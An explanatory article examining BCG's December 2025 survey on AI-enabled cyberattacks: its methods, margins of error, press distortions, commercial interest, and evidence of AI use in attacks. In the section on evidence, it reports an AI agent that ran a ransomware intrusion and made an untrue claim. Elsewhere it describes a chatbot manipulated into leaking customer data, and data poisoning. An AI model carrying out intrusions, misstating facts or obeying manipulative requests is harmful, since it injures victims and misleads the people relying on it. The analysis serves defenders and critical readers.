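# BCG's report that AI-enabled cyberattacks are outpacing corporate defences

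## What did BCG report, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 18 December 2025 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, published *AI Is Raising the Stakes in Cybersecurity*. The short article examines how companies are coping with AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which the attacker uses AI for at least one step. BCG had surveyed 500 senior leaders around the world, and about 60% believed they had already faced such an attack. Only 7% of companies had deployed AI-enabled defence (security tools that use AI to prevent, detect or respond to attacks), while 88% planned to. BCG concluded that attackers are adopting AI faster than companies are modernising their defences.

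### The firm, the report and the press

BCG is a private company that Bruce Henderson founded in 1963, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It advises large and midsize companies, non-profit organisations and governments. BCG (2026) reported a staff of 33,500 and revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025, more than 40% of it from AI and technology services.

BCG sells cybersecurity advice. Its *Our Approach to Cybersecurity and Digital Risk Strategy* advertises help with security strategy, crisis preparation and the secure deployment of AI. It lists Vanessa Lyon and Shoaib Yousuf, the two co-authors BCG named in its press release, among the leaders of that business. Lyon also directs the Center for Leadership in Cyber Strategy, which BCG launched in May 2025 to make security a concern of boards and executives. The centre collaborates with the AI developer Anthropic, and by May 2026 BCG was helping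 clients deploy security products that use Anthropic's model, Claude. A company that followed the report's advice might therefore hire BCG to carry it out. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason to compare them with figures from sources that have no commercial interest in the subject.

In December, BCG released the article, a slideshow with the full survey results, and the press release. People often date the report to January 2026 because much of the press coverage came then, a good deal of it African. Creamer Media's *60% of African companies faced AI-enabled attacks* appeared in South Africa on 6 January. Two days later, Okonji described "a new report" in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, under the title *AI-driven Cyber Threats Outpacing Africa's Defence Capabilities*. Both stories added results for the 50 respondents in Africa, and Okonji also quoted managers from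 BCG's Casablanca office.

BCG asked leaders what they believed, and almost 60% of the African companies believed that they had experienced an AI-enabled attack in the past year. Some accounts reported this belief as fact. The Guardian Nigeria's headline, *60 per cent of African firms suffer cyberattacks as threats surge*, also left out AI. Hamid Maher, who heads BCG's technology hub in Africa, said in Okonji's story that more than half of African businesses "have faced" such attacks.

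In BCG's *Cybersecurity at the Speed of AI* (2026), a weekly brief of 13 May, the chief executive Christoph Schweizer repeated the survey's 60% figure. In June the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan and the trade magazine Arabian Reseller covered the results for the Middle East. All of this draws on the same survey, so it counts as one piece of evidence. BCG also runs a separate yearly survey with the research firm GLG, which is easy to confuse with the survey of 500 leaders. It covers about 300 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for their companies' security. BCG published one round in July 2025 and the next in August 2026.

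### One attack, from first message to ransom demand

An invented example will introduce the terms that BCG and nearly everyone else in the field use.

An attacker reads the website of a kitchen cabinet maker with 2,000 employees, along with the employees' social media profiles, and learns that a clerk called Anna pays the suppliers. Anna receives an email that seems to come from a timber merchant, with a link to an invoice. The link opens a fake login page, where she types in her password. Tricking people into giving away access, information or money is called social engineering, and doing it by message is called phishing.

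Besides the password, the attacker needs the code that the company sends to Anna's phone at each login. The attacker uses an AI tool to imitate Anna's voice from an online video, then calls the help desk and asks for the codes to go to a new phone. The help desk agrees. An AI-made video, image or voice that imitates a real person is called a deepfake.

Forty minutes after taking control of Anna's computer, the attacker reaches the server that holds the company's designs and orders. Those forty minutes are the breakout time. The attacker got into the server through a vulnerability, a flaw in its software. The software's maker had announced the flaw two weeks earlier and released a patch, an update that removes it, but the cabinet company had not yet installed the patch. Criminals had first used the flaw against a victim five days after the announcement, with an exploit, which is a way of using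 a flaw to break in. Those five days are the time to exploit. Any company that takes longer than that to install the patch is exposed until it does.

The intrusion sets off an alert, but it arrives among several hundred others at the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor the company's systems, and nobody opens it until morning. By then the attacker has copied the customer files and started ransomware, malicious software that locks the victim's data. The attacker demands payment in a note on every screen, and the CISO has to explain to the board what happened.

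Security specialists call the steps of an attack, from studying the target to theft or extortion, a kill chain. A defender who blocks one step early enough can prevent the later ones.

The attacker in this story used AI only for the telephone call, but that is enough to make it an AI-enabled attack. It would also have counted if the attacker had only used a chatbot to correct the email's spelling, or if an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps with little or no human direction, had done nearly everything. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe agents that can study a target, exploit its vulnerabilities, steal passwords, move between machines and collect data. A count of AI-enabled attacks gives equal weight to an intrusion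 by such an agent and an attack in which AI only corrected the spelling of an email.

Victims also have trouble telling whether an attack used AI. Anna could not have told from the email whether a person or a model wrote it. Megas and colleagues expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders better understand how attackers use AI. A leader who answers a survey question about these attacks is often guessing, because the company may have faced one without noticing or may blame AI for an ordinary fraud.

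### BCG's argument

BCG says attackers use AI to automate large parts of a cyberattack. They use it to search for vulnerabilities at scale, write realistic phishing messages, clone voices and impersonate executives on live video. In BCG's view, attackers had the advantage over defenders for decades, and AI has made that imbalance far more dangerous. As evidence of harm, BCG cites a deepfake video fraud, robocalls in a cloned voice and a ransomware attack on a health care provider.

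BCG says nearly every organisation now understands the risk, but few are acting fast enough. It uses the 60% figure as evidence that they understand the risk and the 7% figure as evidence that they are acting slowly. The 88% figure means that hardly any company in the survey had rejected AI-enabled defence. If BCG is right, companies intend to adopt it but are struggling to do so.

It gives five reasons for the lag:

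- Budgets are flat. Few companies have increased their security spending significantly because of AI.
- People who know both AI and security are hard to hire.
- Many executives regard AI as a matter for the IT department and leave it there.
- Many of the products on the market are at an early stage. Buyers worry that a supplier will not last, or that they will tie themselves to a tool that soon goes out of date.
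- Regulation is uncertain. BCG's explanation doesn't quite match this heading, since it adds that most regulators have already issued or drafted rules and that most organisations do not know how to implement them.

BCG then describes three shifts that it argues make more of the old defences insufficient. Companies are building AI into their products and daily work, so their AI systems have become targets. Attacks are becoming autonomous, with AI agents running multi-step operations without human oversight and adapting immediately to defenders' actions. Identity checks are weakening because a deepfake can pass for an executive, an employee or a customer, much as the imitation of Anna's voice got past the help desk.

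BCG draws four recommendations from this, addressed jointly to chief executives and CISOs. The board should provide a mandate and funding to deal with AI-enabled attacks. AI should move from an experiment to a regular part of the company's defence, an idea Lyon summarised in BCG's press release as "meet autonomy with autonomy". The company should secure its own AI systems. It should also buy from several vendors, so that it can adopt new tools quickly and does not depend on one supplier.

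### Attacks with AI, defence with AI, and attacks on AI

BCG's argument moves between three subjects that are easy to confuse. NIST separated them in a draft guide published on 16 December 2025, two days before BCG's release. In its slides on the guide, NIST calls them "protecting the enterprise from AI", "using AI to protect the enterprise" and "securing AI in the enterprise".

The cabinet company could meet all of them in a week. The imitation of Anna's voice is an attack that uses AI. Software that learned Anna's habits and locked the account after a login at an odd hour from an unfamiliar place would be defence that uses AI. Now suppose the company also runs a chatbot that can look up customers' orders, and somebody gets it to hand over other customers' addresses by typing a cleverly worded request. To prevent that, the company has to secure its AI system, even though that person may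 have used no AI.

These three problems affect one another. A defensive tool that uses AI is itself an AI system, so an attacker who can mislead it can get past it. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the guide, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will have to deal with all three. But progress on one doesn't show progress on another, since a company can have excellent AI tools in its SOC and still run a chatbot that leaks addresses.

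In BCG's report, the 60% figure covers attacks that use AI, and the 7% and 88% figures cover defence that uses AI. The first of the three shifts and the third recommendation are about the security of AI systems themselves, which none of these figures measures.

Later surveys need the same care. In October 2026, the accounting and consulting firm PwC published a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reported that companies felt least ready for attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, which means tampering with the data from which a model learns. BCG's 60% concerns attackers who use AI against any target, so the PwC result does not confirm it. Townsend (2026), in *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says*, reported that only 22% of leaders in the same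 survey would use fully autonomous AI for defence. That figure is relevant to BCG's second recommendation, but it measures willingness to let AI act alone, which goes much further than having deployed an AI tool.

The spending figures are the hardest to interpret. In August 2026, BCG found in its survey of chief information security officers that companies were raising their security budgets in large part because they had more AI systems to protect. That extra money does not necessarily go toward AI-enabled defence.

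NIST has kept its division but renamed the project page the *Cyber SI Profile*, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In November 2026, it was still reviewing comments on the draft.

### The claims that need testing

BCG's case depends on four claims of fact, and any of them could fail while the others held.

BCG's article supports its claim that AI-enabled attacks are common with only the leaders' beliefs and a few cases. Records of investigated incidents would be better evidence. The claim that AI-enabled defence is rare depends on what counts as AI. Megas and colleagues note that some organisations' use of AI goes no further than security products that use basic machine learning to look for patterns in data. It is unclear whether a leader at such a company would say it has deployed AI-enabled defence, and the 7% could change a great deal depending on the answer.

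BCG's evidence for flat budgets is that few companies had *significantly* raised spending *because of AI*. That figure would not include companies that had raised it moderately or for some other reason. Eight months later, based on its other survey, BCG wrote that security spending "continues strong growth".

The last claim, that the gap is widening, is the most important and the hardest to check. It is about change, but a single survey measures only one moment. Attack and defence also have no common unit, so the gap can't be measured directly. The best available evidence will be measurements repeated the same way each year, such as breakout time and time to exploit, compared with how quickly companies detect intruders and install patches.

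## Who was surveyed, and how precise are the percentages?

BCG says it surveyed 500 senior leaders "across industries and geographies". Neither the press release nor BCG's article gives the survey dates, the leaders' job titles, the size of their companies, how BCG recruited them or how it worded the questions. BCG referred readers to the accompanying slideshow for the full results, but the journalists who covered the survey reported almost none of these details.

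The job titles matter because a finance director and a CISO know different things. The finance director of the cabinet company would remember a fraudulent invoice but might never hear about an intruder the SOC stopped. The CISO would know whether the company's security software uses AI, while the finance director might know only what it costs. A survey of 500 finance directors could give quite different results from a survey of 500 CISOs at the same companies.

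BCG published more about its other survey, a yearly survey of CISOs. The July 2025 results came with a box that named BCG's research partner and described the respondents as CISOs from a range of countries, industries and company sizes. *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), the slideshow for the next round, lists the month of the survey (March 2026) and the number of respondents (302) under its charts. Several charts also include the survey question.

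### The results

The table contains every global percentage from the article and the press release. The head counts are approximate because BCG rounded its percentages. For example, 7% of 500 is 35 people, but any count from 33 to 37 would round to 7%. The last column shows the margin of error each result would have if the 500 leaders were a random sample.

| Result | Share | People out of 500 | Margin (points) |
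|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they experienced an AI-enabled attack in the past year | 60% | 300 | ±4.3 |
| Rank AI cyber threats among their organisation's top three risks | 53% | 265 | ±4.4 |
| Have deployed AI-enabled defence | 7% | 35 | ±2.2 |
| Plan to deploy AI-enabled defence | 88% | 440 | ±2.8 |
| Raised security budgets significantly because of AI | 5% | 25 | ±1.9 |
| Have difficulty hiring people who know both AI and security | 69% | 345 | ±4.1 |
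| AI-enabled defence tools that respondents consider advanced | 25% of tools | unknown | unknown |
| Expect AI-enabled financial fraud to be a critical threat within two years | 43% | 215 | ±4.3 |
| Expect the same of AI-enabled social engineering | 39% | 195 | ±4.3 |
| Expect the same of attackers using AI to find vulnerabilities faster | 28% | 140 | ±3.9 |
| Expect the same of malware that learns and adapts to get past defences | 26% | 130 | ±3.8 |

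The percentages for the four expected threats add up to 136%, so leaders could evidently choose more than one. BCG found high exposure in every industry and named health care and government among the most vulnerable, but it gave no percentages for them and did not explain how it measured vulnerability. If the 500 leaders were split equally among ten industries, each industry would have only 50 respondents.

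BCG described its best-known result in two ways. It wrote in the press release that 60% of *companies* believed they had experienced an attack *in the past year*, and in the article that about 60% of *leaders* believed they had "already encountered" one, with no time limit. A company whose only such attack came two years earlier would count under the article's wording but not under the press release's. If BCG surveyed one leader per company, the percentage is the same for leaders and companies, but each company is represented by one person's belief.

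The 53% is lower than the figure in BCG's July 2025 survey, where 80% of CISOs named AI-enabled attacks as a concern. That made these attacks their top concern, up from fifth place the year before. The two results are compatible because a CISO listing security concerns compares AI only with other security problems, whereas a leader ranking the risks to a whole organisation also has to consider things like falling sales or a lawsuit.

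### What the margin of error covers

A different 500 leaders would have given somewhat different answers. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For the 60% result, p is 0.6 and n is 500. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.4 and dividing by 500 gives 0.00048. The square root of that is about 0.022, and 1.96 times the square root is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If BCG drew many random samples of 500 leaders, about 95 in every 100 would give a result within 4.3 points of the true share. The range for the 60% therefore runs from about 56% to 64%, and the range for the 7% runs from about 5% to 9%.

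These margins are much smaller than the 53-point gap between the two figures, so they don't affect BCG's main contrast. The order of the expected threats is less certain. Fraud leads social engineering by four points, and faster discovery of vulnerabilities leads adaptive malware by two, so another sample could easily reverse the order of either pair.

The formula works only for a random sample, in which every company has a known chance of selection. BCG has not said that it drew one. It might have recruited leaders from its own contacts or from a panel of executives who are paid to answer surveys, and in either case some would have declined. Leaders who worry about AI-enabled attacks may be more willing to answer questions about them. Suppose that 40% of all companies believe they have faced such an attack, and that their leaders are twice as likely to take part as other leaders. The survey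 result would then be about 57%, close to BCG's. A larger sample would not correct this bias. With 5,000 respondents, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.4 points on either side, but the result would still be about 57%.

The choice of regions could have a similar effect. The survey had exactly 50 respondents in Africa, which looks like a quota. If so, BCG chose how much each region counts in the global results. Removing the African companies, however, would lower the global share of companies that struggle to hire only from 69% to about 68%, assuming that BCG gave every answer equal weight.

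The margin of error also doesn't account for wrong answers, which distort small percentages most. If only 20 of the 500 companies had actually deployed AI-enabled defence, but 3% of the other 480 leaders said yes by mistake, that would add 14 companies and BCG would report 7% instead of 4%. Leaders could just as easily say no by mistake, especially if they disagree about what "deployed" means. The 60% figure is also prone to wrong answers, because leaders often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

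In BCG's March 2026 survey of CISOs, 89% of companies reported AI-enabled attacks in the past 12 months, 29 points more than in its survey of senior leaders. If both samples were random, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, so sampling error explains little of the gap. Attacks may have become more common between the surveys, and CISOs probably hear of more attacks than other executives do.

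The questions differed too. BCG gave the CISOs a list of threats that included insecure AI-written code, data leaks to AI tools, and shadow AI (employees' use of AI tools their company has not approved). BCG's chart suggests that the 89% covers the whole list. If so, an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot was enough for a company to be counted as reporting an AI-enabled attack, even if nobody had attacked it.

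### Africa and the Middle East

BCG gave regional figures to the local press. Okonji and the South African site IT-Online published the same African results in nearly the same words, and Arabian Reseller published the Middle Eastern results. A dash in the table marks a figure that does not appear in any of this coverage.

| | All regions | Africa | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 500 | 50 | – |
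| Believe or suspect they had an AI-enabled attack in the past year | 60% | almost 60% | over 70% |
| Prioritise AI to improve their defences | – | half | 70% |
| Raised security budgets significantly | 5% | 3% | none |
| Raised security budgets moderately | – | – | 56% |
| Have difficulty hiring | 69% | 82% | – |
| Advanced tools | 25% | 29% | 32% |

With 50 respondents, the margins of error are about three times as wide as with 500. In the survey, 82% of African companies struggle to hire, so the true figure is probably between about 71% and 93%. The global figure of 69% is just below that range, so African companies probably find hiring harder, provided the sample was fair. No other African result differs clearly from the global one. For example, the share of advanced tools in Africa differs from the global share by only four points, while its margin of error is about 13 points if all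 50 leaders answered.

The 3% of African companies reporting a significant budget increase represents one or two respondents. The formula is unreliable for so few people because it would put the lower end of the range below zero. Under a more exact method, one respondent in 50 is consistent with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. If two more African leaders had reported a large increase, Africa's share would have exceeded the global 5%.

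The 3% and 29% figures don't fit a group of exactly 50 African leaders, because each person would count for 2% and every result would be an even number. The 82% does fit, since it is 41 people. Some of the leaders may have skipped the other questions, BCG may have weighted the answers, or 50 may be a rounded number. Any of these would be ordinary practice, but each would slightly change the margins of error.

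Arabian Reseller did not report how many Middle Eastern companies took part, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error from its story. Even with 50 respondents, a result of zero would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7%, which is too wide a range to distinguish the Middle East's zero from Africa's 3%, Latin America's 4% or the global 5%.

BCG nevertheless used these results to praise the region. Yousuf said in Arabian Reseller's story that the Middle East had "invested ahead of the curve", and the story said the region's 32% for advanced tools was higher than any other market's in the survey. Africa's 29% is only three points lower, a gap too small to be meaningful with groups of this size. The figures for priorities support Yousuf better. If BCG surveyed 50 companies in each region, the 20-point gap between the Middle East's 70% and Africa's half would be slightly larger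 than chance usually produces, but the gap of about ten points between the regions' attack figures would be within the usual range of chance.

Results from a small regional sample can still be worth publishing if they come with a warning. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that fewer people responded in the Middle East and North Africa than in other regions, and advises readers to interpret the findings for that region "with due caution". The coverage of BCG's regional figures included no such warning, although Okonji and IT-Online mentioned that only 50 of the respondents were African.

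### How the wording changed in the press

In its press release, BCG wrote that companies "may have faced" AI-enabled attacks and that they "believe they experienced" them. Okonji and IT-Online kept the second phrase, but other outlets changed the claim or expressed less doubt. In *African Firms Face Growing Vulnerability as AI-Driven Cyberattacks Outpace Defenses*, from the Kenyan site TechTrendsKE, companies "believe they were targeted". This keeps the belief but changes the event, since a company can be targeted by an email that never gets past its spam filter. In Hyperight's *Meeting Autonomy with Autonomy*, companies "report being targeted". The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay wrote that African firms "say they were targeted", but its opening sentence said nearly 60% of them "were affected", which implies harm. Creamer Media used "faced" in its headline and "believe they experienced" in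 its first sentence, so people who read only the headline would not learn that the figure was based on what companies believed.

The result for advanced tools changed even more. BCG's press release described 25% of existing AI-enabled defence tools as advanced. Creamer Media's headline repeated this correctly, but its story said that 25% of *companies* consider the existing tools advanced, which is an opinion about the market. TechTrendsKE wrote that 29% of African firms *possess* advanced tools. The error is understandable, because BCG's Hamid Maher had said that 29% of African businesses "have advanced AI cyber-defence capabilities". BusinessDay printed Maher's version, but then gave the global figure, about a quarter, as the African share of advanced tools. Arabian Reseller wrote that 32% of Middle Eastern firms operate advanced "cybersecurity solutions", without mentioning AI.

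The 25% must describe the tools, or what leaders think of them, unless BCG used a much stricter definition of deployment for the 7%. If a quarter of all companies had advanced AI-enabled defence tools, that would be 125 of the 500 surveyed globally, but only about 35 (7%) had deployed any AI-enabled defence. If BCG asked only those 35 or so companies, the margin of error would be about 14 points.

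News outlets changed other results too. The Guardian Nigeria wrote in a subheading that 82% of firms "can't afford" people with AI and security skills, but BCG had reported difficulty in hiring, which can also mean that there are too few candidates. Creamer Media presented the global ranking of expected threats as the view of the 50 African executives. Arabian Reseller reported that 64% of Middle Eastern firms had "strong demand" for security professionals. That may be a rewording of the hiring question, but strong demand is not the same as difficulty in hiring, so the 64% can't safely be compared with Africa's 82%.

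Most of these changes made the situation sound worse than BCG had reported. It is worth checking any of these figures from a news story against the press release before relying on it.

### BCG's commercial interest

BCG sells cybersecurity advice to companies that need protection, but it also serves investors and makers of security products, who benefit when security spending grows. Its security centre ran the July 2025 survey of CISOs with the part of the firm that serves private equity and other investors. BCG published the results with advice for the makers of security products and the funds that own them.

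A firm with such an interest can influence the result without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, where to draw the line between categories and which figures to put first. The budget result is an example of how this could happen, though not evidence that BCG intended it. Under the heading "Budgets are flat", BCG reported only that 5% of companies had increased theirs significantly. Arabian Reseller's story shows that "significant" meant more than 75%, and that 56% of Middle Eastern companies had raised their budgets by between 25% and 75%, which is hard to describe as flat.

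Even so, an organisation with nothing to sell might have received the same answers from the same people. Much of the evidence about attacks on companies comes from firms that sell protection, because they investigate break-ins and monitor networks. Ignoring every source with a commercial interest would leave very little evidence.

BCG has also published findings that would not help a supplier sell AI. In August 2026, it wrote that many companies "overpromise on offerings that don't truly leverage AI". When BCG repeated the 60% figure in its weekly brief of May 2026, it kept the word "believe", which much of the press had already dropped.

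## What shows that companies have been attacked with AI?

Victims rarely see an attacker at work. After the break-in, the cabinet company would have the email to Anna, perhaps a recording of the call to the help desk, a list of logins, the ransomware file and the note on the screens. Its investigators could use these to work out when the attacker got in, which machine they moved to next and which files they took. It would be harder to tell whether AI helped, because a person could have left almost all the same traces.

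Mistakes in spelling and grammar used to give many phishing emails away, but language models remove them, so Anna can no longer rely on bad English as a warning sign. In *More Organizations Now Reporting AI-Powered Cyberattacks* (Sussman, 2025), Martin Zugec, a technical director at the security company Bitdefender, explains that criminals from Eastern Europe struggled with "a" and "the", which Slavic languages lack, until models began adding them. But Anna can't conclude from good English that a machine wrote an email, because a real timber merchant also writes correctly, and so does a criminal who grew up speaking English.

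Fake voices and faces are also hard to spot. People identify deepfakes correctly only 55–60% of the time, barely better than chance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025). Automated detectors do well in the laboratory, but their accuracy falls by 45–50% on real-world deepfakes. The help desk worker who took the call from "Anna" had little chance of noticing the deception, and software might have missed it too.

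Victims cannot see some other uses of AI at all. *AI drives a new wave of scalable cybercrime* describes criminals who used models to search stolen data, invent identities and check stolen payment cards. The attacker who studied the cabinet company may have spent an afternoon reading its website or had a chatbot summarise it in a minute. Either way, the company's records would show some visits to its public website.

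### Evidence that can show AI use

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' records. When an attacker uses a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it can keep the requests, answers and account details, so investigators can read what the attacker asked for. AI companies have exposed several campaigns this way. But each company sees only its own service, and an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no such records. A request also doesn't show that the attack succeeded.

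Malware can contain evidence as well. Some programs call a language model while they run, so anyone who finds the file can read the program's instructions to the model in ordinary English. In 2025 the security company ESET found such a program, named it PromptLock, and thought it was the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, the program used its stored instructions to make an OpenAI model, running locally, write malicious scripts on the spot. ESET was right that the program used AI, but a team at New York University had built it as an experiment, and it had no victims. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says it doesn't work outside a laboratory.

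Sometimes the evidence of AI use is the intruder's behaviour. In 2026 researchers concluded that an AI agent had carried out a ransomware attack they called JADEPUFFER. HIPAA Journal reported that the agent searched for passwords, moved between systems and adapted when its first attempt at one step failed. Paubox's *Researchers document first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent* adds that it corrected its own mistakes and made a claim that was not necessarily true, as language models often do. Each clue is weak alone, since a skilled person with good scripts can also recover quickly from an error. Together they make a reasonable case for the researchers' conclusion, though it is still an inference from behaviour.

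When an attack involves a fake video or voice, investigators can look for the public recordings the attacker used to make it. The Hong Kong police did this in the $25 million fraud that BCG cites.

Gathering this evidence takes specialists and time, and usually happens only after a serious incident. A finance director or even a CISO answering a survey will seldom have it for the past year's attacks, most of which failed and were never investigated.

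### What the surveys count

Several other organisations have tried to count AI-enabled attacks. Sussman reported the results of a Bitdefender survey, and IBM (2026) published a study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025 (PPC Land, *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*). The table compares these counts with BCG's two surveys.

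| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, December 2025 | 500 senior leaders | Belief that the company had an AI-enabled attack in the past year | 60% |
| Sussman, October 2025 | 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries | An attack in the past 12 months that the respondent believes involved AI | 63% |
| BCG, March 2026 | 302 CISOs | At least one of seven AI-related threats in the past 12 months | 89% |
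| IBM, July 2026 | Malicious breaches at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | The attacker used AI | 25% |
| PPC Land, on the FBI's 2025 figures | 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime | The complaint refers to AI | 2% |

Bitdefender asked respondents whether their organisation had "experienced an attack that you believe involved AI", and the result is close to BCG's 60%. This agreement doesn't show that either figure is accurate, because both surveys asked what people believed, and both groups have the same difficulty recognising AI. If people commonly blame AI for any well-written phishing email, both figures are too high.

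The results by country point to this problem. The share of respondents who reported such an attack was 74% in the United States, 71% in Singapore, 67% in Germany, 62% in the United Kingdom, 55% in Italy and 52% in France. If Bitdefender surveyed 200 people in each country, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about nine points between the United States and France, so it probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap. Criminals may attack American companies more often, or American staff may hear more about AI and suspect it more readily, but the answers to Bitdefender's question can't be used to tell which.

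Bitdefender's own specialists gave a less alarming account than the 63% might suggest. Sean Nikkel, who leads a threat intelligence team there, told Sussman that the feared widespread automation of attacks had not happened, and that his team generally saw people typing the usual commands by hand. Zugec said that AI-powered malware worried him least among the AI risks in the survey. These comments, from October 2025, fit the survey result if attackers mostly used AI to write the phishing email and did the rest themselves.

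### Inside the 89%

BCG's survey of CISOs has the highest figure and the most detailed results. BCG asked which AI-related threats each organisation had experienced and how serious the impact was. The table below adds the shares of companies that reported an insignificant, moderate or significant impact, so figures may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Threat | Reported it | Reported a significant impact |
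|---|---|---|
| AI-driven targeted social engineering | 73% | 14% |
| AI-enabled fraud | 69% | 9% |
| AI-assisted exploitation of vulnerabilities | 55% | 9% |
| AI-powered malware | 41% | 10% |
| Shadow AI | 67% | 13% |
| Vulnerable code written by AI | 66% | 13% |
| Data leakage to AI tools | 65% | 13% |
| At least one of these | 89% | 35% |

Only the first four are attacks. BCG groups the other three as insider threats, which come from employees' carelessness.

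Without the insider threats, the 89% figure would still be at least 73%, because 73% of companies reported AI-driven social engineering, which is an outside threat.

The figure for serious harm is much less certain. BCG counted a company in the 35% if any of the seven threats had a significant operational or financial impact on it, and no single outside threat had such an impact at more than 14% of companies. Outside attackers could therefore have seriously harmed anywhere from 14% to 35% of companies, depending on how much the groups affected by each threat overlap. Outsourcing Today nevertheless reported that 35% of organisations had suffered significant impact from "AI-enabled attacks", and in the next sentence named data leakage as the greatest AI-related risk. BCG had also used the word "attacks" in its article, although it used "threats" in the heading.

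These results appear to come from all 302 respondents, the sample cited on the threat chart. The 35% figure could not have come from the smaller sample of 70 given on a different slide, about the controls that companies use to protect their AI systems, because 24 out of 70 is 34% and 25 out of 70 is 36%.

BCG's slides also give reason to doubt the answers. Apparently 80% of organisations have incomplete information about AI threats and can't identify what an AI-powered phishing attack would look like in their own systems, though the slide's layout leaves some doubt about which percentage belongs to this statement. Yet 73% reported AI-driven social engineering, and only 5% said they were unsure. If both figures describe the same 302 companies, at least 53% of them reported this kind of attack while admitting that they could not recognise a common form of it. Some may have learned from an outside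 investigator that AI was involved, but many were probably guessing.

### Why a count of breaches gives a lower figure

IBM's 25% is a share of breaches, while the BCG and Bitdefender figures are shares of companies. A company that suffers several attacks has several chances to meet one that uses AI. The average company in BCG's survey of CISOs reported three significant breaches in a year. If each breach had a 25% chance of involving AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three did would be

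1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

With eight breaches it would be 90%. So AI could be involved in a quarter of breaches and still have been used against well over half of companies. This doesn't prove either figure right, because real breaches are not independent and IBM and BCG studied different companies.

Counting breaches is a stricter test than counting attacks, because a phishing email that an employee deletes isn't a breach. Companies usually investigate breaches, so they should know more about them than about the emails their filters stopped. But IBM's announcement doesn't explain how the organisations established that an attacker had used AI.

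ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* reported that the figure had risen to 25% from 16% the year before, a 56% increase. In the earlier year, AI-generated phishing was the most common type, at 37% of AI-related breaches, followed by deepfake impersonation at 35%. In 2026 deepfake impersonation came first, AI-enabled malware second and AI-generated phishing third, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Attackers may well have changed their methods, but victims may also have become more willing to suspect a deepfake. A year of news about AI could also have raised the overall figure by making victims more likely to suspect that AI was involved.

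At the other extreme, only 22,364 of about a million complaints to the FBI referred to AI. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4%. But these figures are of little use for measuring attacks on companies. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported, and such scams usually target private individuals. The count also omits cases in which nobody noticed or suspected AI.

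### How a paper reached 80% of ransomware attacks

Researchers who start from records of attacks can still go wrong if they assume that AI was involved. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an MIT Sloan working paper published in April 2025 by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 to AI. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

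The paper links 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that it describes as using AI. It names eight such groups, and the attacks it lists for them add up to exactly 2,272. The paper evidently counts every attack by a group it labels as a user of AI. A gang that once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note would therefore have all its attacks counted as AI-driven, including those in which it used no AI.

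The result therefore depends on how a few groups were labelled. If the label is wrong for LockBit alone, which was responsible for 815 of the attacks, the share falls from 81% to 52%. If the label is right only for FunkSec, the smallest of the eight groups with 74 attacks, the share falls below 3%. FunkSec is a plausible case, since Zugec told Sussman that its members were beginners who asked on criminal forums how to start, got the help they needed from AI, and then launched successful attacks.

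For some of the other groups the evidence was thin. To support the label for the Akira group, Siegel and colleagues cited a page with "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, which is a prediction about the year after their data ended. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were programs from 2017 that spread between computers by following fixed instructions, as worms had done for decades.

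Security researchers criticised the paper later in 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, said the claim was also untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, ridiculed the method. MIT Sloan then removed the paper and posted a note saying it was updating the work in response to recent reviews. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

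Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware groups are using more AI, that researchers should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare now. The first point may be true, but the paper's method could not show it. If LockBit doubled its attacks without changing its techniques, the paper's count of AI-driven attacks would rise by 815.

BCG's article and press release don't use the 80% figure, so the paper's withdrawal doesn't directly weaken them. But it is a reason to be cautious about any figure for AI-enabled attacks published without an explanation of how the use of AI was detected.

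### BCG's three cases

BCG supports its survey with three cases it calls "AI-enabled breaches". It doesn't name the companies, but two of the cases are easy to identify.

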